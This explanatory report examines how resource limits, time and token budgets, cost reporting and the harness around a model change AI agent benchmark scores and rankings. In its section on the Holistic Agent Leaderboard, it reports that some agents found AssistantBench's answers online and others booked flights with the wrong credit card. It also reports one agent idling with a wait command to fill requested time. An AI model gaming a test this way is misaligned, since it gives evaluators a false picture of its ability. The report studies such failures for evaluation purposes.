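Models with similar scores on a single try can score very differently when they have to answer consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs are in a picture. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, these five averaged 85.8%.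 Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be correct.

Much of this drop comes from adding variants, not from repeating the same question. The five best models still scored between 93.8% and 97.5% when they had to answer the same question correctly four times. GPT-6.2 Astra fell only from 97.8% to 97.5% under that requirement, but to 92.4% when it also had to answer all the variants. Its remaining mistakes were mostly on questions it consistently got wrong. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to consistent failures and half to variation between attempts.

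These rates don't apply directly to agents or to everyday questions. The models answered in one step without tools, and Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People who tried one question from each group answered 90.8% correctly, but nobody asked them to answer the same question again or to try the variants, so their consistency is unknown.

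## Giving agents the same machines, time and money

Even if two agents start from the same state and face the same chance events, one may have a bigger machine, more time or more money to spend. Coding agents, like the programs in Tileworld, depend on their machines. They install software, compile programs and run tests while they work, and any of these steps can run out of memory or time.

Resources therefore belong in the task specification. If the task is to compile a large program, an agent that starts eight compilers at once may succeed with 16 gigabytes of memory but crash with 2, while an agent that compiles one file at a time succeeds with either amount. An evaluator who tests two agents on machines of different sizes has given them different tasks, even if the instruction, the files and the checker are the same.

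### Six resource settings for one agent

Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends how many processors and how much memory to use for each task. When Anthropic ran the benchmark on its own computers, its scores didn't match the public leaderboard, and as many as 6% of the tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* attributes the mismatch to how strictly the recommendations were enforced. The software that runs containers has one setting for how much memory to reserve and another for how much a container can use before the software kills it. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a container that exceeded it even briefly was killed. The leaderboard's hosting provider allowed containers to exceed it briefly.

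In February 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured the effect. One Claude model in one harness attempted the same tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended resources to no limit at all. The main results were:

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| As recommended, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to 3 times the recommendation | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
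| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Tripling the limit prevented most of the crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the agents that had crashed would not have reached a correct solution anyway. Removing the limit altogether reduced errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4. Even if every attempt that no longer crashed had passed, that would explain less than half of the gain. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that work only with plenty of resources, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

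One of the tasks involves fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some models begin by installing the usual Python data science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in functions, which needs far less memory. Giving every agent the same small machine therefore favours the second approach, and a large machine removes that advantage. The evaluator has to decide how much memory to allow, as well as whether to give every agent the same amount.

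Anthropic also varied the memory for 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. Five times the usual memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, probably because repairing existing software needs less memory than many Terminal-Bench tasks.

The effect went in the same direction for several Claude models but differed in size, and Anthropic has not rigorously tested other developers' models. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a change of machine would reverse the ranking of two competing models. Anthropic advises distrusting leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. Many leads at the top of current leaderboards are that small. In Artificial Analysis' results for Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 64.1%. If one of these scores came from a different evaluator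 with a larger machine, the ranking would be weak evidence of which model is better.

### A guaranteed amount and a hard limit

Anthropic recommends that each task specify a guaranteed amount of resources, which the machine reserves for the agent, and a higher hard limit, at which the machine kills the container. The gap between them allows for brief peaks in memory use, while the hard limit still stops agents from succeeding simply by using more resources. The benchmark's maintainers choose the limit by running an agent at both amounts and checking that the scores agree within noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard limit of three times the recommended resources met this condition and cut infrastructure errors by almost two thirds.

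The phrase "within noise" makes this rule depend on the size of the experiment. Anthropic could not distinguish a difference of 2 points from chance, but the same difference could become statistically significant with more attempts, and the rule would then require a lower limit. Maintainers can avoid this by deciding in advance how large a difference they will accept and running enough attempts to detect it.

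Buchanan and colleagues used a simpler rule when they repaired Terminal-Bench 2.0. Where resources were too tight, they aimed for at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the checker needed. The rule requires no experiments with agents and keeps the limits close to what the task's author intended. But it guarantees only that the reference solution will fit, and another correct solution may need more.

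Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted Anthropic's method, and Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's article, ran the calibration experiments. According to Terminal-Bench, running the tasks with far more resources than they needed made it possible to choose settings that don't affect the scores. One of these settings is a uniform eight-hour time limit, which leading models now rarely or never reach. Most of the remaining errors occur when a model refuses a task or exceeds its maximum output length.

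Agents given the same limits can still use different amounts of resources. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes ran out of time. Part of such a difference can come from the effort setting, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, a page that republishes the leaderboard, warns that its token and cost totals are not adjusted for this setting, and that higher effort raised them without a proportional gain in score.

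A specification also has to say how the evaluator enforces a limit. The testing software in *GateTruth* (2026), a study of chip-design benchmarks, checks an agent's tokens, time and tool calls only between steps. A long command can therefore run past the agent's budget before the next check, when the software stops the agent and grades whatever it has produced. Agents that work in a few long steps can gain extra time this way.

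### What a time limit measures

Time limits decide many results. Buchanan and colleagues found that over half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had hit the time limit. With the usual limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, a basic harness that comes with the benchmark. Allowing up to 32 times as long closed most of that gap, and it reduced the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini from 30 points to 5. Most of Codex's advantage was therefore speed, which should count in a comparison for people who need results quickly but not in one meant to show which problems an agent can solve.

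Clock time also depends on things outside the agent. A model answers more slowly when its provider's servers are busy, and Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, though it hasn't measured this formally. Two identical agents can therefore get different amounts of work done within the same time limit.

Agents also don't necessarily use the time they have. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents to work on 222 tasks for three set durations each, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. It removed the benchmarks' own time limits, so each agent decided when to stop. GPT-6 Astra worked about 12 times as long when asked for the longest duration as when asked for the shortest, but Claude Fable 5.1 worked only 1.9 times as long. Some of Astra's time was idle, because in 14 of 158 attempts with clear records it appeared to finish and then ran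 a command to wait.

Scores were the same for the shortest and longest requested durations on nearly two thirds of the tasks, and higher for the longest on about a quarter. Each agent attempted each task only once per duration, so some of these differences are luck. The experiment also tested whether agents work for as long as requested, not how well they could use the time if their harness made them continue.

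### Tokens or dollars

An evaluator who wants equal budgets has to choose a unit, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose agent A uses 2 million tokens and $2 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time. Agent B uses 0.5 million tokens and $5 per attempt and succeeds 50% of the time. If attempts are independent and there is a reliable way to pick out a correct result, an agent with success rate p that makes n attempts succeeds with probability

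1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Budget for each agent | Attempts by A | A succeeds | Attempts by B | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 1 | 40% | 4 | 94% |
| $10 | 5 | 92% | 2 | 75% |

B is far ahead when both get the same number of tokens, but A is ahead when both get the same amount of money, because a million tokens cost $1 from A and $10 from B. With 2 million tokens each, A spends $2 and B spends $20. With $10 each, A uses 10 million tokens and B uses 1 million.

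Customers pay in money, so comparing agents by dollar cost is usually more useful for choosing a product, but the comparison can go out of date when a provider changes its prices. Token counts don't depend on prices, but a token isn't a standard amount of work, because a large model does more computation per token than a small one and models divide the same text into tokens differently. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024), an early comparison of reasoning methods under limited budgets, also notes that providers may charge different rates for the tokens a model reads and those it writes, so two agents with the same token total can have different bills. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 was among the most efficient models on three of eight benchmarks when measured by tokens, but on only one when measured by cost.

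Limiting clock time would give yet another comparison. If attempts can run simultaneously, a one-hour deadline doesn't limit how many an agent makes, as long as each fits within the hour.

Both assumptions in the example favour repeated attempts. If A always solves the same 40% of tasks and B always solves the same 50%, repeated attempts don't help, and B leads under any budget that pays for one attempt by each. Real agents fall between these extremes. In the repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified described earlier, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts. It would have solved 88% if its attempts had been independent and had the same chance of success on every task.

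The other assumption is that correct results can be recognised reliably, but checking them can be expensive. For a legal report, somebody would have to read all five versions, and the cost should include that person's time.

An agent's score also depends on how it divides its token budget between attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared one long attempt with ten short ones using the same total number of tokens, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, ten attempts raised the share solved from 41.7% to 60.6% with a total of 5 million tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, they raised it from 65.7% to 72.0% with 10 million tokens, but helped only above roughly 5 million, because with fewer tokens each attempt ended before it could get far. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse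 on Terminal-Bench with ten short attempts even at 10 million tokens. Giving every agent the same total can therefore still favour one of them if the evaluator makes them all divide it the same way.

### Reporting score against cost

An evaluator can let each agent use as much as it normally does, instead of making budgets equal, and report the cost beside the score. This would have shown the sevenfold difference in token use among the tied agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1 lists both cost and score. Many buyers would prefer its eighth-place agent, which scored 76.2% for $198.05, to its seventh-place agent, which scored 78.0% for $493.85. Each score has a margin of 1.2 points.

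*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends plotting each agent as a point, with cost on one axis and accuracy on the other. One agent dominates another if it is better on one measure and no worse on the other. The agents that no other agent dominates form the Pareto frontier, and a buyer needs to consider only those. The cost has to include failed calls, attempts that ran out of time and results the agent discarded. Otherwise an agent that tries ten times and submits its best result would seem as cheap as one that tries once.

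Like Goodwin's dominance between agents, this relation can leave pairs unranked. In the example, a single attempt by A is cheaper than one by B but less accurate, so neither dominates when we compare dollars. If we compare tokens instead, B dominates because it uses fewer and succeeds more often. If the buyer can retry, two attempts by A cost $4 and have a 64% chance of success, which dominates a single attempt by B.

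A single number can combine cost and success. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the expected cost of an attempt by its probability of success:

cost of a success = cost per attempt / probability of success

The result is the average amount a buyer spends if they keep trying until an attempt succeeds, which is $5 for A and $10 for B. The order is again reversed in tokens, since A uses 5 million and B uses 1 million. An agent that can never do the task has an infinite cost.

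Cost per success is misleading when the buyer can't keep trying. An agent that costs 2 cents per attempt and succeeds 1% of the time costs only $2 per success, but a buyer who gets one attempt has a 99% chance of failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore favors keeping accuracy and cost separate and letting buyers set a minimum accuracy or a maximum cost.

Another solution is to put a price on success. A review of ways to measure agents' ability (METR, 2026) includes a score that subtracts what the user spends from what the result is worth. If a success is worth V dollars and only one attempt is possible, A is worth 0.4V − 2 on average and B is worth 0.5V − 5, so B is better if V is above 30. If the user can retry until one attempt succeeds, A is worth V − 5 on average and B is worth V − 10, so A is better for any V. This method gives a definite answer for one user, but a public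 leaderboard has readers with different values of V.

### Scores over a range of budgets

A point on a cost plot shows an agent's score at only one level of spending. Brown argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, that benchmarks should report curves showing how the score changes as the budget grows, because single numbers don't show what models can do with more computation.

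How much this matters depends on the benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with budgets well above the usual ones. The average gains, in percentage points, were:

| Benchmark | Usual budget per attempt (tokens) | Extended budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
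| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. The gain on Terminal-Bench is small because the starting point was already generous. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* draws on the same research and reports a gain of about 25% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro when the token budget rises from 1 million to 10 million.

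In these experiments, a model could submit many answers, and on most benchmarks a task counted as solved as soon as any answer was correct. The curves therefore show whether a model found a solution within the budget. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in attempts without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

A small token budget can understate the difference between old and new models. AISI measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 80% probability. For the best recent models on security tasks, this length rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gain more from the extra tokens than older ones, so progress over the past year looks faster at the larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at the same budgets, over a wide range.

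A low limit can still be useful for ranking agents. In an earlier report, AISI kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens because, without it, the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate how long a task they could complete. The limit understated what the models could do but allowed AISI to compare them.

Agents' curves can cross, and then their order depends on the size of the budget. In *SceneActBench* (2026), which tests agents on three-dimensional scenes, raising the limit from 10 steps to 150 improved overall scores by 12.0 to 27.7 points and changed the order. In the example with agents A and B, the order depends on the budget's unit rather than its size. A is ahead at any budget set in money and B at any budget set in tokens, as long as the budget covers an attempt. With a curve, the evaluator doesn't have to choose one budget size, but still has to choose a unit or publish a curve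 for each.

Researchers can also get different curves from the same agent depending on how they apply the budgets. *SceneActBench* scored intermediate results from longer runs, so one run covered every budget. METR warns that this is not equivalent to separate runs with different limits, because an agent that expects to have a week may spend the first day differently from one that has only a day. It recommends telling agents their budget and how the evaluator will score them.

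Separate runs avoid that problem but add noise. *TML-Bench* (2026) gave data-science agents 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds and took the median of five successful runs at each limit. Average performance generally improved with time, but 17 of the 40 individual curves (42.5%) dipped at least once. Some agents may have used the extra time badly, but with only five runs per point, many of the dips could be due to chance.

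An evaluator can rank agents by the area under their curves. *AgentBalance* (2025) does this separately for token cost and for delay. This method rewards agents that do well across the whole range of budgets, but it weights every budget equally, including those a particular user would never choose.

The main obstacle to measuring curves is the number of tokens required. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation with five runs on each of 107 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens per run, which allows up to 27 billion tokens for one model. A statistical model fitted to 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, was enough to tell successive generations of models apart. The short runs were less informative about what a larger budget would make possible, because it was hard to predict which new tasks new models would solve.

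## Whether the software around the model should be the same

Two agents with the same machine and budget can still differ in model and harness. If GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex passes more tasks than Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, the cause could be the model or the harness. Running both models in one harness rules out a difference between harnesses, but the comparison is fair only if that harness suits both models equally well.

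### Three positions

Some researchers want to test every model in the same harness, the software around the model, so that differences in scores come from the models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that leaderboards otherwise credit models with gains that came from the harness. They accept two designs: one specified harness for every model, or a grid in which every model runs in several harnesses. SWE-bench Pro has a standard harness, and Epoch AI recommends mini-SWE-agent, a small harness that gives the model a single command-line tool.

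The opposing view is that each model should use the harness that suits it, because a common one may favour some models. Zhang and colleagues concede that any standard harness contains design choices that affect models differently, and that using the same one for every model hides whatever a better harness could add. Training can also make a model depend on a particular harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites research in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness scored up to 29 points lower in another. AI companies also sell harnesses by claiming that they suit particular models. Z.ai, for example, advertises that its model scores 2.4 points higher in its own harness than in Claude Code.

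A third view is that the agent is the model and harness together, and that only these pairs can be ranked. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) argues that a bank should validate the pair, because its customers deal with a model inside software that controls the model's information and tools and may review its actions before they take effect. Zhang and colleagues reply that customers do use the pair, but that anyone who reads a leaderboard as a ranking of models still needs to know what the model contributed.

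### A harness as three procedures

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, give a formal definition. A harness is a triple of procedures, h = (C, U, T), that runs a model m on a task x. C builds the text that the model sees, U carries out the model's action and updates the state, and T decides when to stop. Starting from the task's initial state, the harness repeats these steps for as long as T(sₜ) = 0:

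cₜ = C(sₜ)

aₜ ~ πₘ(· | cₜ)

(oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(· | sₜ, aₜ; x)

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from". The state s contains the history, the files, any plan, the state of the environment and the remaining budget. The model contributes only πₘ, the probability it assigns to each possible response to the text c. The agent is the pair (m, h).

For a coding agent, C might select the instruction, the list of tools and the last twenty messages. U runs the model's command and records the output o. T checks whether the model has marked the job as finished or run out of time.

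The definition shows why Goodwin's division of an agent doesn't match the division into model and harness. Goodwin separates an agent's controller from the sensors and effectors that connect it to the world. If the model were the whole controller, a common harness would fix only the sensors and effectors. U contains these, but T makes a decision that belongs to the controller and C chooses what the model remembers, so a common harness also fixes part of the controller. Zhang and colleagues even call the harness "the controller" and the model a policy that it governs. Goodwin compares whole agents, as the third position recommends. He defines "capable" and "perceptive" by keeping the sensors and effectors and considering the best controller for them, whereas the second position calls for keeping the model and finding the best of everything else.

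Wang and colleagues also break down an agent's score in a way that makes the dispute measurable:

score = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε

Here μ is the overall average, α is the model's effect, β is the harness's effect, γ is their interaction, and ε is the variation between repeated runs. If every γ is zero, a better harness raises all models by the same amount, and any common harness gives the same ranking. For example, model A might score 60 in one harness and 70 in another, while model B scores 50 and 60. But if B scores 75 in the second harness, the interaction has reversed the ranking, and somebody has to decide which harness is right for the comparison.

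One study measured how much the model and the harness affect scores by running five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 attempts. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and repeated runs for 18%. When agents had to find facts in long patient histories, the harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for 40%. GPT-OSS-120B answered 36% of these questions correctly in one harness and 80% in another.

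Much of the difference in scores between harnesses came from whether the agent gave an answer at all. Wang and colleagues examined ten pairings of a model with one of two kinds of task. In eight of them, the share of questions answered differed by as much as 54 points between harnesses, while scores on the questions that the model answered in every harness differed by only 2 to 6 points. They also built a harness with removable parts. Removing its planning tool lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success on browser tasks by 18 points but left Qwen3.6-35B's unchanged, so this interaction between model and harness can be traced to a single part.

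### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* provided early large-scale evidence on harnesses. It tested nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service, in 21,730 attempts that cost about $40,000. In earlier work, only two of these benchmarks had results for four or more of the models in the same harness.

On two benchmarks, the researchers compared a general-purpose harness with one designed for each benchmark's kind of task. The specialised harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing the results of research papers and in 11 of 12 on software repair, but the general-purpose harness cost less in 20 of the 24. Zhang and colleagues report some very large gaps from the leaderboard's data. For example, on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 68% of the tasks with the specialised harness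 and 34% with the general-purpose one.

On Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on websites, the better harness depended on the model's developer. Claude models scored higher in Browser-Use, which automates a browser, and OpenAI's models scored higher in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Choosing either as the common harness would have favoured one company. Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577, about nine times the $171 for GPT-5 in SeeAct, although their accuracy differed by only two points. Both the model and the harness changed in this comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the difference in cost came from either.

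Testing every pairing quickly becomes expensive. An evaluation cost an average of $13 on the cheapest benchmark and over $450 on Online Mind2Web. The researchers left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected including it to cost about $20,000.

In the logs of these attempts, the researchers found several ways a harness can distort a score. The harness that came with τ-bench's airline tasks included real test tasks among its worked examples, so the researchers discarded its results. In AssistantBench, a set of web searches, agents' instructions were to return a blank answer if they found nothing, but the harness's instructions were to return an answer and mark it "false". Some models then explained why they had no answer, which lowered their scores. On three benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or an unavailable file in roughly 40% of failed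 tasks.

Some harness faults affect only certain models. Many harnesses contained code written for particular models, and when OpenAI removed a setting for o3 and o4-mini, several harnesses stopped working with those models. Using the same harness for every model can therefore put one company's models at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to their ability.

The logs also showed behaviour that was not visible in the scores. In eight attempts on AssistantBench, agents found the benchmark's answers online. Other agents booked flights with the wrong credit card, an error that lowered their scores no more than declining to answer would have.

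### Model rankings that changed

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the harness directly. They chose three models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard and ran each in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice per task. The minimal harness kept the whole history and never retried a failed tool call. The improved one compressed the history and retried failures, and the full one also checked each step, detected repeated loops and could return to an earlier state. The pass rates, in percent, were:

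| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness, the software around the model, moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. The variance between harnesses was on average 7.8 times the variance between models. A different model scored highest in each harness, and the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons.

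The gain from a better harness is convincing because all three models improved at each stage. The reversals in the models' order are much weaker evidence. With three harnesses, two models either keep the same order throughout or reverse it in exactly two of the three comparisons between harnesses, so three pairs of models can produce at most six reversals. If the models were equally good and only luck decided their order in each harness, six reversals would still occur about 47% of the time.

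The ratio of 7.8 also depends on what went into the grid, and would fall to about 3.3 without the minimal harness. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that 7.8 holds in general, and they limit their argument to long tasks and models of similar ability. In the medical study, the same ratio was between 0.18 and 0.64 with all five models, but reached 1.45 on the patient-history tasks when Wang and colleagues included only three of the models. The ratio can be high even if every harness ranks the models identically, because, as Wang and colleagues prove, the interaction adds equally to both variances.

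Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, found a clearer reversal. They tested 66 configurations: five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks, plus Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex on each. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, the two strongest models passed:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
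| PI | 19 | 38 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| The developer's own | 31 | 35 |

When both models use the same harness, the choice of harness can produce a five-task lead for Claude or a 19-task lead for GPT. If each model uses its developer's harness, GPT leads by four tasks, and if each uses its best harness in the table, GPT leads by two. Each agent had only one counted attempt at each task, so the small leads could be luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the 19-task lead or the swing of 38 percentage points between OpenHands and PI.

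Li and colleagues traced some of these differences to how a harness handles errors. PI's command line has no default time limit, so a command that never finishes can block the agent until the deadline. GPT-6 Astra set its own limit on more than half of its commands in PI and did well there. When Kimi K3 worked in PI on a task about moving text in an image, it started a graphics program that hung, and the attempt failed after 40 minutes. In openJiuwen, the same kind of command timed out after five minutes, and Kimi found the mistake and passed.

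OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, which ended 55 of Kimi's attempts. In 48 of them, Kimi had repeatedly called the editing tool without including the text to write. Kimi scored highest in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. However, openJiuwen is a toolkit from which Li and colleagues built their own coding agent, and on two of the benchmarks that agent gave the model the time remaining. The comparison therefore also reflects their design choices.

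Models didn't always score highest with their own developer's harness. Claude scored highest with Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks, but GPT didn't score highest with Codex on any of them. In *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), Codex ranked fifth or sixth of seven harnesses for all three GPT-5.6 models. Letting developers choose their own harnesses therefore isn't the same as giving each model the harness that suits it best.

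Yao and colleagues tested ten models in these seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks, with one attempt at each. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points, partly because the model kept calling a file-reading tool that the harness Goose doesn't have. Other models read the files through Goose's command line. Models with higher average scores generally had smaller differences between harnesses.

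GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score in six of the seven harnesses, but Kimi K3 ranked third in OpenCode and ninth in Claude Code. Testing all models in the same harness might therefore identify the strongest model but give a misleading rank to another.

Harnesses can also affect whether agents follow rules. Huyut tested four open-weight models in a simulated bank, running each model on 156 cases with each of five harnesses (3,120 attempts). The gap between a model's best and worst harness ranged from 1.9 to 11.5 points. Of the four models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next handled the most cases correctly when a second copy of the model reviewed its actions, but the fewest when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them in view. The evidence that the harness affects models differently fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

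No harness fixed the models' mistakes in counting days, such as when they had to work out whether a customer was still within a 14-day withdrawal period. The reviewer made no difference on those cases, perhaps because it made the same mistake. Overall, though, it reduced the share of cases with a rule violation from 9.6% to 6.4%. A bank comparing bare models would not have discovered this improvement.

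### Rankings and scores that hardly changed

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about rankings. They gave agents 36 research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up a program or improving a machine-learning model, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code ran in Claude Code, in their developers' own harnesses and in OpenCode, an open-source harness. Each agent made three attempts at every task, and each attempt was scored from 0 to 1.

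The three models ranked in the same order in every setting, both by average score and by the best of three attempts. Each model's best-of-three score differed by at most 0.035 between harnesses. Average scores changed more. Compared with Claude Code, the developer's own harness raised GPT-5.5's average by 0.019 and Kimi's by 0.055, and OpenCode raised them by 0.014 and 0.046. Li and colleagues conclude that the harness mainly affects how consistently a model reaches results that it can also reach with other harnesses.

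The stable ranking is less surprising given how far apart the models' scores were. In Claude Code, Opus 4.7 averaged 0.739 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.663, so GPT-5.5's gain of 0.019 in its own harness closed only a quarter of the gap. The experiment shows that a model with a clear lead can keep it when the harness changes, but it provides little evidence about models that are nearly tied.

Liu and Han questioned whether many reported harness effects exist at all. Earlier studies had usually run each pairing once, so nobody could tell a change of harness from ordinary variation between runs. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, then repeated runs with nothing changed. They used the 45 hardest tasks for all the models and a larger set of 445 scorable tasks for four of them. On the hard tasks, the median shares of results that changed were:

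| What changed between two runs | Tasks with a different result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

No harness led consistently. On the larger set, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 of the hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode, even though the model's developer also makes Claude Code. If a harness were reliably better at certain tasks, the tasks that only it passed in one run should be the same in the next. Liu and Han tested this on two models and found that such repeats happened about as often as chance would predict.

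A repeat run also prevented a false conclusion. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other on the first run of the larger set. On the second run, OpenCode scored 3.4 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, a difference that would have been statistically significant if that had been the only run. With both runs combined, no difference between the harnesses was significant.

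Liu and Han did find large effects for particular pairings of model and harness. On the larger set, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B. When a response reached the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue but OpenCode didn't, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, however, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent over two runs. Testing only one of these models would have led to the wrong conclusion about how OpenCode performs with the other.

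Cost varied more consistently than success. For Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost 8% more per attempt than the cheapest, but for GLM-5.3-Flash it cost three to four times as much. One reason is that a harness sends standing instructions and tool descriptions with every request, and these take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. However, a harness with shorter instructions isn't always cheaper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used more tokens in total in mini-SWE-agent than in Claude Code, because it took 141 steps instead of 104 and each step resent a growing history.

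### What could reconcile the findings

The studies differ in how many harnesses and models they compared, how often they repeated each attempt, and what they measured:

| Study | Models × harnesses | Tasks | Attempts per task | Gap between one model's best and worst harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 100 software repairs | 2 | 8.5 to 13 points |
| Yao and colleagues | 10 × 7 | 274 office and software tasks | 1 | 5.0 to 9.5 points, and 39.2 for one model |
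| Li and colleagues (66 configurations) | 5 × 4, plus two developers' own | 63 terminal tasks | 1 | 6 to 27 points |
| Huyut | 4 × 5 | 156 banking cases | 1 | 1.9 to 11.5 points |
| Li and colleagues (research tasks) | 3 × 3 settings | 36 research tasks | 3 | at most 0.035 out of 1, best of three |
| Liu and Han | 7 × 3 | 45 hard software repairs | 1 to 3 | usually no more than reruns, but 14 points for one pairing |

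Luck probably explains some of the smaller gaps. If repeating a run on 274 pass/fail tasks changed 13% of the results, as it did on Liu and Han's hard tasks, the best and worst of seven equally good harnesses would be about 4 points apart on average. *Harness-Bench* gives partial credit, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that a 5-point gap between the best and worst of seven harnesses needs a repeat run before anyone relies on it, while the 39-point gap does not. Too little data can also hide real differences. On 45 tasks, Liu and Han's method would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, which is why their firmest conclusions come from the larger set.

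The quality of the harnesses matters too. Most of the large gaps with a known cause involve a specific failure, such as a command without a time limit, a response cut off halfway, or a call to a tool that the harness doesn't provide. Widely used harnesses no longer have many of these failures, at least with popular models. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. If a researcher connects one harness carefully and another hastily, the scores will reflect that difference in care.

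Zhang and colleagues found large effects on SWE-bench Verified, while Liu and Han found small ones on the same benchmark. This may be because Zhang and colleagues deliberately built a poor harness and two better ones, while Liu and Han used three finished products. Simplicity alone can't explain why the poor harness did badly, because mini-SWE-agent is also very simple and kept up with the others. The step limit may have contributed, since Zhang and colleagues stopped every agent after 50 steps, which leaves little time to recover from mistakes. Agents in Liu and Han's study often took more than 100 steps on hard tasks.

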